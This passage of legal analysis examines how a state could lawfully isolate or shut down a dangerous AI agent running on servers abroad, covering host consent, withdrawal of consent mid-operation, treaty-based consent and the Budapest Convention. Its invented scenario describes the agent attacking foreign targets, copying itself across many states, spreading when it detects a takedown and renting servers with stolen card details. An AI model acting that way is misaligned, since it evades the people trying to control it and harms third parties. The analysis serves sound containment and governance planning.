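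In a virtual hub, the machines could be shared, as in the invented case. Foreign courts could order the Saudi provider to produce, disclose or preserve a customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce those orders. O'Connell does not list orders to stop a program, but *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (Al Tamimi & Company, 2025) describes the foreign state's enforcement powers more broadly. Saudi authorities would keep the right to intervene if an activity threatened the country's vital interests, but an agent that attacked only foreign targets might not threaten them.

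Saudi Arabia could also cancel an arrangement on national security grounds, but the privileges would continue for a transition period. Al Tamimi & Company put this period at 120 days for virtual hubs, which is much shorter than Luxembourg's 24 months but still far too long for an emergency.

The World Economic Forum recommends that these agreements define requests for access by the host or third parties, and that all such requests be logged. A host that expects takedown requests also needs the name of a person in the other government who can approve one within an hour. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg requires it to name its authorised representative, but doesn't require that person to be reachable at night.

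### What the company's home state can claim

State C cannot veto the operation. One of its companies owns the machines, but the data centre is not on its territory, so State A's entry does not violate its sovereignty. State C may instead have a claim through diplomatic protection, a state's right to seek redress when another state unlawfully injures one of its nationals. For this purpose, a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, as the International Court of Justice held in the Barcelona Traction case in 1970. A head office in State C would not be enough if the company were incorporated elsewhere.

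State B's permission does not end this claim, because the right belongs to State C. But State C would have to show that the company was treated unlawfully, not only that it lost money. Governments regularly restrict the use of property to protect the public, and disconnecting one server for 48 hours to stop a dangerous agent is easy to defend. State C would have a better case if the specialists destroyed forty racks when unplugging one machine would have worked, or if State B chose this data centre because of its owner's nationality. The company would usually have to try State B's courts first.

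State B is the more likely target of such a claim because it owes foreign companies on its territory certain standards of treatment under customary international law, and often under an investment treaty too. It may also be responsible for what State A's specialists do. Under Article 6 of the ILC Articles, their conduct counts as State B's if State A puts them at State B's disposal and they exercise State B's governmental authority. If they keep taking orders from State A, State A is responsible for their conduct, but State B is still responsible for its decision to let them in.

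State B could try to prevent claims by making every data centre operator accept emergency takedowns as a condition of its licence. That would weaken the company's own complaint. It is doubtful that the condition would bind State C, because, as the Commission noted, there is a long controversy over how far investors can waive diplomatic protection in advance.

### The odds when copies run in many states

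A self-copying agent may force State A to ask many governments for permission at once. If copies are running in 12 states, and each state independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all of them do is only about 28 per cent (0.9^12).

The 0.9 is only illustrative. The calculation assumes that all 12 states are equally likely to agree, that their answers are independent, that State A has found every copy, and that the agent does not spread further before the deadline. Each new host multiplies the chance of unanimous agreement by 0.9, so a thirteenth would reduce it to 25 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all 12 hosts agree, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.991.

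Independence is the least realistic assumption, because all 12 governments will be looking at much the same evidence. Suppose that in half of all emergencies the evidence is strong and each state agrees with probability 0.99, while in the other half it is weak and the figure is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the results change:

| Permissions State A needs | Independent answers | Answers that depend on shared evidence |
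|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 28% | 48% |
| At least 11 | 66% | 65% |
| At least 10 | 89% | 80% |
| At least 9 | 97% | 91% |

Hosts that share evidence tend to agree or refuse together, which helps State A when it needs every host's consent but hurts it when it can proceed despite two or three refusals. If some host governments tend to refuse whenever their rivals agree, however, the chance of unanimity could fall well below 28 per cent, and in principle to zero.

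Whether ten permissions are enough depends on the agent. If the harm comes from the volume of an attack, stopping most of the copies reduces the harm roughly in proportion. If a surviving copy can rebuild the rest within hours, ten permissions may achieve very little, and acting on them early could give the agent time to move. In that case, State A might do better to wait for the last two answers and act everywhere at once.

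A government that refuses to admit foreign specialists may still be willing to stop the copy using its own staff. If half of the states that would otherwise refuse or answer late stopped their copies in time, the probability of success in each state would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and the chance of stopping all 12 copies would rise from 28 to 54 per cent. State A's first message should therefore let every host choose between admitting the specialists and using its own staff.

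## Withdrawing consent while an operation is under way

A host state that has let foreign officials in can tell them to stop. The leading judgment on how it does so is the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), in a case that the Congo brought against Uganda. Although that case concerned thousands of soldiers who stayed for years and a takedown may last minutes, both raise the question of who can end consent and when.

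### How the Congo's consent ended

Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew President Mobutu in May 1997 with the support of Uganda and Rwanda. Rebels hostile to Uganda were operating from the eastern Congo, and Kabila's government let Ugandan troops cross the border to fight them. The government did not object to their presence, and in its written pleadings it referred to operations it had authorised from September 1997. As late as July 1998, it let Ugandan units move to Ntabi, inside the Congo, to fight the rebels more effectively.

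On 27 April 1998 the Congo and Uganda signed a Protocol on Security along the Common Border, agreeing that their armies would cooperate to keep the border secure. The Congo later argued that this wording did not invite either army into the other's territory. The Court read the Protocol as allowing the Ugandan troops to remain, because the Congo had not objected to them before signing it and accepted a third Ugandan battalion afterwards, which brought the force to about 2,000.

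Relations broke down that summer. On 28 July Kabila published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence. He didn't mention Uganda, but in the last sentence he announced "the end of the presence of all foreign military forces" in the country. The Congo told the Court that it had not named the Ugandans because there were very few of them and, unlike the Rwandans, they were not suspected of plotting a coup. Uganda replied that the statement concerned only Rwanda, and that the Congo could not withdraw its consent without formally denouncing the Protocol.

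The Court found Kabila's July statement ambiguous and did not settle its meaning. It relied on a summit at Victoria Falls on 7 and 8 August, where the Congo accused Rwanda and Uganda of invading it. The Court held that the Congo had withdrawn its consent by the end of the summit at the latest.

Uganda's argument about the Protocol failed because the Congo had given its permission before the Protocol existed. The Protocol continued that permission but was not its legal basis, so the Congo could withdraw the permission at any time "without further formalities being necessary". This reasoning does not settle what happens when a treaty is the source of the consent and restricts its withdrawal.

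*Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (2005) called the choice of 8 August rather arbitrary. Kateka, whom Uganda had chosen to sit in the case, listed four other possible dates between 28 July and 11 September, and read the Congolese leaders' statements as complaints not meant to withdraw consent. That reading is hard to accept for an accusation of invasion, since a government that calls foreign troops invaders can hardly still be agreeing to their presence. But Kateka was right that the Court set only the latest possible date for the end of consent and did not identify when it actually ended.

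The Congo had consented only to Ugandan operations near the eastern border against rebels who raided across it. In August 1998 Ugandan forces instead captured the towns of Beni, Bunia and Watsa and their airports. All three towns are close to the border, but the Court considered these assaults so clearly outside the two governments' understanding that it did not matter exactly when consent had ended.

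### The Lusaka ceasefire

On 10 July 1999 the Congo, Uganda and four other states signed a ceasefire agreement in Lusaka. Foreign forces had to stay in their recorded positions until their withdrawal began, and leave within 180 days of the signing. The parties revised the timetable twice in 2000. In September 2002 the Congo and Uganda agreed in Luanda on a new deadline of 100 days, which they later extended. The last Ugandan troops left on 2 June 2003. Uganda argued that by accepting a withdrawal timetable, the Congo had consented to the troops' presence in the meantime.

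The Court disagreed. In its view, the Congo had agreed to an orderly way of ending the situation on the ground without accepting that the situation was lawful. It recognised one exception, a clause in the Luanda agreement that allowed Ugandan troops to stay on the slopes of Mount Ruwenzori until the two countries had arranged security along the border.

In his separate opinion, Parra-Aranguren (2005) objected that this left Uganda in an "impossible legal situation". Its troops' presence was unlawful if they stayed until the agreed dates, but Uganda broke the agreements if they left in any other way. He concluded that the Congo had consented to the troops' presence from 10 July 1999 until they left, though not retroactively. Kateka also read the Lusaka agreement as consent for at least 180 days.

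Uganda faced a real dilemma, because the Lusaka agreement required its troops to stay where they were. But it faced that dilemma only because its forces were already in the Congo unlawfully. If an occupied state made an invader's presence lawful by accepting a timetable, it would have to give up part of its claim to get an orderly withdrawal.

Parra-Aranguren's reading is more persuasive when the foreign forces entered with permission. If the host withdraws its consent and then agrees on a departure date, there is no earlier wrong for it to tolerate, so the agreement looks like new permission for the forces to stay while they leave. The same distinction would apply to a takedown. If State A's specialists broke into a server and State B told them to be out by six o'clock, State B would not have approved the break-in. If State B had invited them, the same message would probably allow them to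 stay until six to finish up.

### Who can withdraw consent, and how clearly

The power to withdraw consent should normally belong to whoever had the power to give it. On 16 May 1967 an Egyptian officer told the commander of the United Nations peacekeeping force in Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, to pull troops back. The Secretary-General insisted that any request for withdrawal come to him directly from the Egyptian government, as the United Nations' *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* records. The foreign minister sent a formal request on 18 May.

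State A cannot wait two days for confirmation. If a duty officer at State B's cyber agency phones and tells it to stop, State A can ask State B's foreign ministry whether the officer speaks for the government, but it should pause in the meantime if it can do so safely. A mistaken pause delays the operation, and that delay may be serious if the agent is spreading fast, but carrying on despite a valid objection violates State B's sovereignty. The data centre company's objection does not withdraw State B's consent, but State A should still listen, because the company's engineers may have noticed a danger that neither government knows about.

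The withdrawal must also be clear enough for State A to understand. The Court did not set a test, but it accepted an accusation of invasion as a withdrawal, so a government need not use the word "consent". State B could probably also withdraw consent through conduct, such as cancelling the passwords it gave State A or having its police order the team away from the machines. Asking how much longer the operation will take would not be enough. If State B's meaning is unclear, State A should ask at once, because it has to prove that it had consent and so bears the risk of misunderstanding.

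An objection that State B's officials discuss only among themselves should have no effect on State A, but State B may not need to address State A directly. Kabila addressed his statement to the Congolese people, and the Court questioned its wording, not its audience. If State B's prime minister announces on television that the operation is over, State A should not continue merely because it has received no written notice.

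### Time to leave

Once State A knows that State B has withdrawn its consent, anything further it does on State B's territory needs another legal basis. Lieblich writes that an armed intervention becomes aggression when consent ends. The Court found that Uganda had gravely violated the ban on force, but did not call its conduct aggression. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim committee report, applies the ban on force to troops who overstay, even if they never fire a shot.

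There is no general grace period when a state withdraws consent. *Military assistance on request* (2011), a non-binding resolution by the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, allows a state to withdraw its consent "at any time". The resolution concerns troops sent to help with unrest short of civil war. Hafner's preparatory report, *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (2009), drew on the clause about overstaying troops in the UN definition of aggression. Hafner reasoned that if a state can unilaterally end a treaty admitting foreign troops, it must also be able to end permission it gave unilaterally.

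When a host state withdraws consent, it is sensible to assume that its permission to enter included permission to leave safely. Invited troops may then take as long as they physically need to depart, but may not continue their mission. Without this assumption, an invited army's presence would become unlawful as soon as its host objected, even though 2,000 soldiers cannot leave immediately. The assumption is an inference from the nature of an invitation, and no court has clearly established it.

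Governments often avoid the problem of consent being withdrawn mid-operation by agreeing on a notice period. France's 2018 agreement with Burkina Faso on French troops allowed either side to end it with one month's notice. Burkina Faso gave notice in January 2023, and the French special forces ended their operations there the following month.

On 16 March 2024, Niger's military government revoked its agreement with the United States "with immediate effect", but around 1,000 American personnel stayed while the two governments negotiated. On 19 May they agreed that the Americans would leave by 15 September, which they did. Niger tolerated a six-month withdrawal, but that does not show that the United States had a right to that time.

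A month's notice would be useless for a takedown, but the two governments could agree on a much shorter period. State B might give permission on the condition that State A stops taking new actions within 60 seconds of an objection, and then allow State A ten minutes to leave the machines in a stable condition.

### An objection halfway through a takedown

The objection may come too late to prevent some of the harm that State B fears. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, if an act does not continue over time, any breach occurs when the state performs it, even if its effects last. If State A deletes a file at 2.05 a.m. with State B's permission, an objection at 2.10 does not make the deletion unlawful. But if State A is still blocking a server's traffic at 2.10, the act is ongoing and State A needs permission to continue. Article 30 requires a state to stop a continuing wrongful act.

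Suppose the agent is now running on 20 machines in State B's data centre. State B has allowed State A to isolate all of them remotely for 48 hours and to copy the logs that show which addresses the agent contacted. It has also asked State A to move the programs of State D's ministry to a clean machine first. State A's script isolates one machine a minute. At 2.10 a.m., when ten machines are isolated, State B's foreign ministry writes: "Stop the operation. We no longer agree to it." The script is then moving records belonging to State D's ministry off the eleventh machine, and an interruption could corrupt them.

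State A must stop copying logs and halt the script before it reaches the other nine machines. If the script isolates the twelfth machine at 2.12, State A has acted without consent, even though none of its staff pressed a key after the objection. State A has a better excuse for a command it sent a second before the objection and could not recall than for a long list of commands it could have cancelled.

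State A cannot finish the takedown after State B withdraws consent, even if it believes that stopping partway is worse than never starting because the ten surviving copies may detect the attack and spread. It should tell State B about that risk immediately. But the danger from the surviving copies was the reason for the operation, and State B has decided to end the operation despite that danger.

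State A can still ask State B to isolate the remaining copies itself. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. State B may breach that duty if it refuses the request and knowingly lets the agent attack other countries. State A might then be able to take countermeasures, but an objection at 2.10 does not by itself put State B in breach.

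State A should tell State B about the half-finished transfer and ask to complete it. If it gets no answer in time, it can argue that its original permission included leaving the machine in a safe condition, just as an invited army may use the roads to leave even after the invitation is withdrawn. That argument would cover moving the remaining records, but not isolating the eleventh machine afterwards.

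If State B expressly forbids even the transfer, State A can no longer rely on implied permission. To plead necessity instead, State A would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of State B. Losing control of a hospital's power supply might qualify as such a peril, but losing a few hours of a ministry's records rarely would. State A also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. State B would point out that State A started the transfer, and State A would reply that it did so at State B's request.

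State A isolated the ten machines lawfully and has no duty to undo that work. It should not reconnect them on its own initiative either, because that would be a new operation on State B's territory and would put ten copies of the agent back online. If the machines stay offline without further action by State A, it can leave them alone.

If the isolation depends on State A's equipment continuing to block traffic, State A must give State B control of the block so that State B can decide whether to keep it. It is much safer to arrange this before the operation starts, because otherwise, if State B did not reply, State A would have to choose between continuing without consent and releasing the agent.

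State A should also stop using any passwords State B gave it, return any hardware it removed, and list every change it made and every tool it left behind. Removing those tools remotely would mean entering the machines again, so State A should ask State B whether to remove them or leave that to State B's staff.

The logs that State A copied before 2.10 are harder to classify. Copying them was lawful, and State B's withdrawal does not change that. Whether State A may keep and use them depends on what State B originally allowed. If the permission did not address this, State A should give State B a full copy and share the logs with nobody else until the two governments agree on what to do with them.

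## Whether consent given in a treaty binds a state that later objects

Suppose State A and State B signed a treaty five years ago that allows each to isolate servers on the other's territory that are running a dangerous agent. State A now invokes the treaty, and State B's new government refuses. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so State B seems to have given up the right to refuse. But many lawyers think foreign officials may act on a state's territory only while that state continues to consent. The Armed Activities judgment did not resolve this conflict, because the Congo's permission to Uganda did not come from a treaty.

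Most of the practice concerns treaties about soldiers, and it doesn't all carry over to servers.

### The Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus

Cyprus became independent of Britain in August 1960 under a constitution that divided power between its Greek and Turkish communities. In the Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus promised to remain independent and to accept neither union with another state nor partition. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom became guarantors. Cyprus Mail's *The influence of guarantors in Cyprus talks* (2025) explains that after a breach the three had to consult each other. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone to restore the state of affairs the treaty had created. The treaty does not specify whether that action may include force.

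On 15 July 1974 the National Guard, led by officers from Greece, overthrew President Makarios and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey invoked the treaty and landed troops on 20 July, and the UN Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention that day. The coup collapsed three days later and the president of parliament took office under the constitution, but in mid-August Turkey launched a second offensive and occupied more than a third of the island. The Council then recorded its "formal disapproval" of the unilateral military action against Cyprus.

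The condemnation of Turkey is weaker evidence about revoking consent than it looks. States may have thought that the treaty never allowed force, or that Turkey exceeded the treaty's aim, since occupying a third of the island did not restore the order of 1960. Kareklas (2022) investigates whether the treaty allowed force in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, using the diplomatic records of the negotiations. According to a legal opinion on the website of the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Greek Cypriot authorities argued before the European Commission of Human Rights, in their case against Turkey, that the intervention violated the treaty, and so appeared to accept that the treaty was valid. The ministry has an obvious interest in that point, but it is a fair one. Cyprus could accept the treaty and still deny that it had agreed to an invasion.

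### The African Union and ECOWAS

African states later used much clearer wording. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to. Another paragraph lets a member request intervention, so Article 4(h) must cover cases where the member has not asked. Lieblich notes that a state involved in the conflict has no vote in the Union's Peace and Security Council, which recommends intervention to the Assembly.

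The Union came close to using this power in Burundi. In December 2015, during the violence that followed President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term, the Council approved a force of 5,000 and said it would recommend intervention under Article 4(h) if Burundi did not accept the force within 96 hours. Nkurunziza replied that Burundians would fight the troops, and the heads of state declined to send them. *More Stick and Less Carrot* (Niyo, 2025) treats this as support for the view that treaty consent needs to be confirmed at the time of the intervention. But the heads of state may instead have been unwilling to fight their way into Burundi or to set a precedent that could be used against them.

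*Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2023) describes the security protocol that the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted in 1999. Article 25 lists the situations it covers, including the overthrow or attempted overthrow of an elected government. In these situations, a Mediation and Security Council can authorise any form of intervention by a two-thirds majority.

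In the Gambia, ECOWAS relied on an appeal from the elected president as well as on the protocol. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 2016 and refused to leave. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath in neighbouring Senegal, and hours later 7,000 ECOWAS troops crossed the border. Senegal told the Security Council that the troops were responding to Barrow's appeal. In Sierra Leone in 1997, Nigeria already had a treaty right to help the government against internal threats, but it too acted on a fresh request from the president, whom soldiers had just driven out.

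Niger was a harder case. On 26 July 2023 soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, and four days later ECOWAS gave them a week to reinstate him or face military intervention. Burkina Faso and Mali, which also had military governments, warned that they would consider an intervention a declaration of war. ECOWAS announced a standby force on 10 August but never deployed it.

ECOWAS probably would not have made that threat if all its members had thought the protocol had no effect once a government objected. But these cases include no intervention that other states accepted solely because of the treaty when those in control objected.

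### Why present consent might matter

Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war whom Lieblich cites, holds that a functioning government can always withdraw its consent to foreign force, even consent given in a formal treaty. The ban on force is a peremptory norm, so no treaty can override it, and it applies in full once the government withdraws consent. Some critics go further and conclude that a treaty permitting force against the host's later wishes is void.

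This argument is circular. Everyone agrees that valid consent can make foreign force lawful, and the dispute is about whether consent given years earlier is still valid. If it is, the treaty does not conflict with the peremptory norm. Niyo similarly argues that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter applies only where consent is absent, so ECOWAS members have not contracted out of the Charter by agreeing to intervention among themselves. Buchan and Tsagourias also consider the consent in the protocol specific enough, because the protocol lists the triggering events and lets ECOWAS's organs decide whether they have occurred. They treat whether Niger had to reaffirm that consent in 2023 as a separate question.

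In *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, David Wippman gives a better reason for requiring present consent: foreign troops intrude so directly on a state's autonomy that the state must presumably keep the right to send them away. In a later passage that Lieblich quotes, Wippman adds that such interventions can also affect international peace, and concludes that "the will of the State at the moment of intervention" should prevail over its will when it signed. Every treaty of this kind would therefore contain an implied right of revocation. Soldiers are a special case because they endanger people who had no say in the treaty, and because a government that regards them as invaders may fight back.

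Lieblich acknowledges the objection that states can sign away much more than this. Two states may merge, and if a state can agree to end its own existence, it should be able to agree to an occasional intervention. But a merger normally gives the people of both states a part in one political system. Cypriots had no vote in Turkey, and their country remained a separate state that the Charter protected.

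A right of revocation would also weaken treaties against coups, because any junta could revoke the consent as soon as it took power. Wippman discusses Tom Farer's proposal for a Caribbean treaty that would let the other parties restore an elected government at that government's request or, if they could not reach its members, by a two-thirds vote. In Wippman's view, people who have seized power but do not yet control the country cannot revoke the state's consent by themselves. Niyo would also restrict revocation after a coup, at least for a time. According to Lieblich, Wippman argued that the government of Cyprus could not withdraw the consent in the Treaty of Guarantee unless both communities agreed.

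These limits restrict who may speak for the state, but they don't affect the state's own right to revoke its consent. They are also easy to abuse. When Turkey intervened in Cyprus in 1974, it was also the country best placed to claim that it knew the wishes of the Turkish Cypriots.

Lieblich calls permission for future interventions "forward-looking consent" and concludes that, on the traditional view, a state can withdraw it whatever the treaty says and without following its formalities. Lieblich suggests a possible exception when a government fails to protect its population from mass atrocities. That exception might help the African Union against a government committing genocide, but it does not help State A.

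The Institut de Droit International adopted two relevant rules in its 2011 Rhodes resolution. Article 5 allows a state to withdraw consent to military assistance "irrespective of the expression of consent through a treaty". Article 4 requires a fresh request in each case, even if a treaty already provides for the assistance. If the host government cannot be reached, the treaty consent would still stand under Article 5 alone, but Article 4 would require the troops to wait for a request. The treaty could then only settle matters such as command and costs beforehand.

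Article 4 is the more cautious rule, but the resolution's narrow scope makes it doubtful that the article reflects general law. An International Law Association committee, whose mandate runs until 2026, is working on a broader study that includes consent given by treaty.

### Remote suspension and other action short of force

The case for present consent is much weaker if State A's specialists only cut a server's network connections, working from their own country and without damaging anything. They still need State B's permission, but the rule against foreign police work is an ordinary rule, which states can vary by treaty. A treaty that let State A isolate a server over State B's objection would not conflict with a peremptory norm unless the isolation had effects comparable to armed force. Wippman's reasons are also weaker here, because nobody's life is at risk and the two countries are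 unlikely to go to war over one disconnected server.

International courts have held states to treaty commitments about their own territory even after those states objected. In 1921 Germany refused to let the British steamer Wimbledon carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all countries at peace with Germany. Germany pleaded neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, but the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in 1923, reasoning that the power to make binding commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. Luxembourg made a similar commitment when it agreed to keep its officials out of Estonia's data embassy, and it probably could not ignore that commitment just because its government changed its mind.

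In 1960 the International Court of Justice found that Portugal had a right to move civilians and goods across Indian territory to its enclaves, but not soldiers, armed police or weapons. That right came from long practice, so the judgment is only an analogy for treaty consent. But it suggests that State A would have more trouble relying on an old treaty to send armed officers to the data centre than to isolate a server remotely.

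The history of the UN Emergency Force in Egypt, however, suggests that a host state can withdraw consent despite an earlier agreement. Wippman recounts that in 1957 Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld recorded an understanding with Egypt that the force would stay until both sides considered its task complete. When Egypt told the force to leave in 1967, Hammarskjöld's successor concluded that the United Nations was legally required to comply, which critics disputed because of the earlier agreement. But isolating one server for 48 hours demands far less of a host than having foreign soldiers in the country for a decade, even as peacekeepers.

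Wippman would let a state that hosts peacekeepers revoke its consent on reasonable notice. With a remote takedown, even a few hours' notice might give State A time to finish the operation, so whether State B could stop it would depend on the length of the notice.

Much also depends on what the treaty grants. A promise to give permission is different from permission already given. No court has ruled on a treaty about takedowns, but these are reasonable readings:

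| What the treaty provides | State A wants to send troops | State A wants to isolate a server remotely |
|---|---|---|
| State B will give permission when asked | A refusal breaks the treaty, but State A may not enter | A refusal breaks the treaty, but State A may not act |
| State A may act once certain conditions exist | An objection probably ends the permission | The permission arguably lasts until the treaty ends |
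| State A may act unless State B objects | An objection is lawful and ends the permission | An objection is lawful and ends the permission |

### Ending the treaty

State B can try to withdraw from the treaty, but probably not in time to affect an operation that night. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. On 28 January 2024, Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali announced that they were leaving ECOWAS with immediate effect. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's written notice, and ECOWAS treated them as members until 29 January 2025. During that year, Niger's government, which had taken power in a coup, was still formally subject to a protocol against coups.

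Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The party must then give at least 12 months' notice. The Treaty of Guarantee has no exit clause. It predates the Convention, so Article 56 does not apply to it directly, but a guarantee of a new state's constitutional order looks designed to be permanent. A right to leave would be easier to infer for a treaty on cooperation between cyber agencies.

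State B could plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. It would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. It could not rely on a change that its own breach caused.

States rarely escape a treaty by arguing that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Hungary made this argument in a dispute with Slovakia over a system of dams on the Danube, citing political change, the project's reduced profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, partly because the treaty allowed the parties to take new knowledge into account.

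Electing a government that dislikes the treaty would not release State B from its consent either. State B might have a better argument if it had agreed to the isolation of rented servers in a few commercial data centres, and those servers later came to run most of its hospitals. State A would reply that anyone signing a treaty about AI expects the technology to spread. State B would also normally have to follow the Convention's three-month notice procedure.

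### When the refusal is itself a breach

State B's objection can breach the treaty and still leave State A without permission. This is likely if State A wants to send troops, or if State B promised in the treaty only to give permission when asked. Similarly, a builder whose client refuses to open the door may sue for breach of contract but may not break in.

Under the articles of the International Law Commission, State A can demand that State B perform the treaty and compensate it for the loss caused by the refusal. Germany had to pay for the Wimbledon's delay and detour, and those losses were easy to calculate. But State A would have to prove that isolating the server would have prevented the later damage, and State B could point out that the agent already had copies elsewhere. State A could also suspend its own obligations under the treaty if the breach was serious enough, for instance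 by no longer admitting State B's specialists to its data centres.

Countermeasures may put more pressure on State B. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state meet its obligations. For example, State A might suspend a trade concession it owes State B under another treaty. It must normally call on State B to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate, not involve force, and end when State B complies.

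State A might claim that isolating the server is itself a countermeasure. It would have a serious argument if the isolation was remote, brief and reversible. But countermeasures are supposed to induce State B to perform its obligation, whereas State A would be taking the access that State B had refused. If State A could always do this, State B's power to refuse would have little effect.

State A can ask the International Court of Justice for an urgent order if both states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Germany did so on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona carried it out anyway.

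## Consent of the private data holder under the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025 edition), usually called the Budapest Convention, already gives foreign police advance consent to reach data in another state if a private person agrees. It opened for signature in November 2001. Its parties must criminalize hacking and related acts, give their police powers to find and secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, 82 countries had joined by August 2026, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

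### What Article 32 permits

Article 32 allows a party two kinds of access to data "without the authorisation of another Party". Under paragraph (a), its authorities may read publicly available data wherever it is stored. Under paragraph (b), they may use a computer in their own territory to access or receive data stored in another party if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with lawful authority to disclose it to them. For example, a fraud victim in State A whose emails are on a server in State B can open the mailbox for State A's police. Nobody in State B has to approve, and State A has no duty to notify State B.

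State B's permission is still legally necessary, but State B gave it by joining the Convention. The victim's agreement is only the condition for that permission to take effect. Article 32(b) is therefore one of the particular rules that give private consent a legal effect it lacks under Article 20 of the ILC Articles.

State B can't opt out of Article 32 when it joins the Convention, because that article is not on the closed list of provisions open to reservations. It can leave the Convention, but if it gave notice on 10 March, its departure would take effect on 1 July.

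Article 32(b) gives no access to data in a state that has not joined the Convention, because that state has not agreed to its terms. Article 32(a), which covers public data, has no such limit. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access and jurisdiction* (2012), a report by a working group of the Convention's parties, suggested that reading public data for criminal investigations had become customary international law.

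### Who can agree to disclosure

The Convention does not define who has lawful authority to disclose data. The committee of its parties set out a shared but non-binding interpretation in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3 Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014). In one of its examples, the police arrest a suspected drug trafficker while a mailbox is open on the suspect's phone. The police may read the mailbox if the suspect voluntarily agrees and they are sure that it is stored in another party's territory.

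Consent is voluntary if nobody forced or deceived the person, so a court order to hand over data falls outside Article 32(b). Some countries accept consent that a suspect gives in return for lesser charges or a shorter sentence. Accepting a website's terms of service may not be enough, even if the terms mention sharing data with the police, because most parties require explicit consent.

A company can consent to the disclosure of its own data. But the guidance note says service providers are "unlikely" to be able to consent for their users, because they normally hold the users' data without owning or controlling it. The 2012 report went slightly further, suggesting that a provider might disclose a customer's data if the terms of service allowed it, but it said that providers could probably disclose only data they owned, such as traffic records, in the usual case.

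In the invented case, the data centre company could therefore probably give State A its own network logs, which show what addresses the agent contacted, if data protection law allowed it. It probably could not hand over the contents of a customer's disk. State A needs the consent of whoever rented the server to obtain those. If the agent broke into a server rented by an innocent online shop, the shop has good reason to agree. If the agent's operator rented the server, the operator will probably refuse. If the agent opened the account itself with stolen card details, there may be nobody who can consent. Only State D can agree to disclose its ministry's files.

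Article 32(b) doesn't require the person consenting to be in the investigating state, though the committee assumed they normally would be. They could be in the host state or a third country. However, many parties object if foreign police directly approach someone on their territory, and some treat it as a crime. State A's police should therefore be careful about phoning the data centre's engineers in State B, and calling the company's head office in State C could cause the same problem there.

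Article 32(b) does not apply if the police are unsure that the data is in another party's territory. The guidance note leaves each state to judge such a search under its own law and international law. In a survey from 2009 and 2010, summarised in the 2012 report, most of the 18 countries that replied let their police read data through a suspect's running computer if the data's location was not apparent. Only seven allowed this without the suspect's cooperation once the data was clearly abroad. Rules like these give the police a reason not to find out where the data is, and with an agent that moves between machines, they could often truthfully say they did not know.

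### Differences between national laws

Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says in *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2024) that the law of the investigating state determines whether consent is lawful and voluntary. But for half of the countries in the earlier survey, it also mattered whether the person had authority to disclose the data under the law of the place where it was stored. Consent that satisfies the investigating state's courts may therefore still be defective in the view of the state where the data was stored.

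Portugal and Romania have statutes that expressly let foreign authorities obtain data stored there with the consent of someone legally authorized to disclose it. France applies Article 32 directly only to public information. Eurojust explains that providers covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may be able to disclose personal data on a basis other than the user's consent. For example, a provider that decides how and why it uses the data may disclose it to protect someone's life, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate. That could apply if the agent were attacking a hospital. Eurojust still thinks these providers may have very little room to disclose users' data voluntarily.

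### Reading data and stopping a program

The most important limit for a takedown is that Article 32(b) covers only accessing and receiving stored data. It does not mention altering, blocking or deleting data, or stopping a program. In October 1999, G8 ministers, including Russia's, had already agreed in Moscow on a broader principle that covered "accessing, searching, copying, or seizing" data with consent.

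The Convention defines computer data to include programs. With the consent of someone with lawful authority to disclose the data, State A could therefore obtain a copy of the agent, probably including its weights, and study it in its own territory. It could not rely on Article 32 to shut down the original.

Other articles support this reading. Article 19 requires each party to give its authorities the power to "render inaccessible or remove" data, but only in computer systems on its own territory. Under Article 31, State A can ask State B to seize or secure data stored on State B's territory. The drafters provided for disabling data, but left it to the host state's officials. Articles 4 and 5 require parties to criminalize deleting data or seriously hindering a computer system "without right". State B could therefore prosecute State A's specialists if they deleted the agent when the customer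 had agreed only to disclosure.

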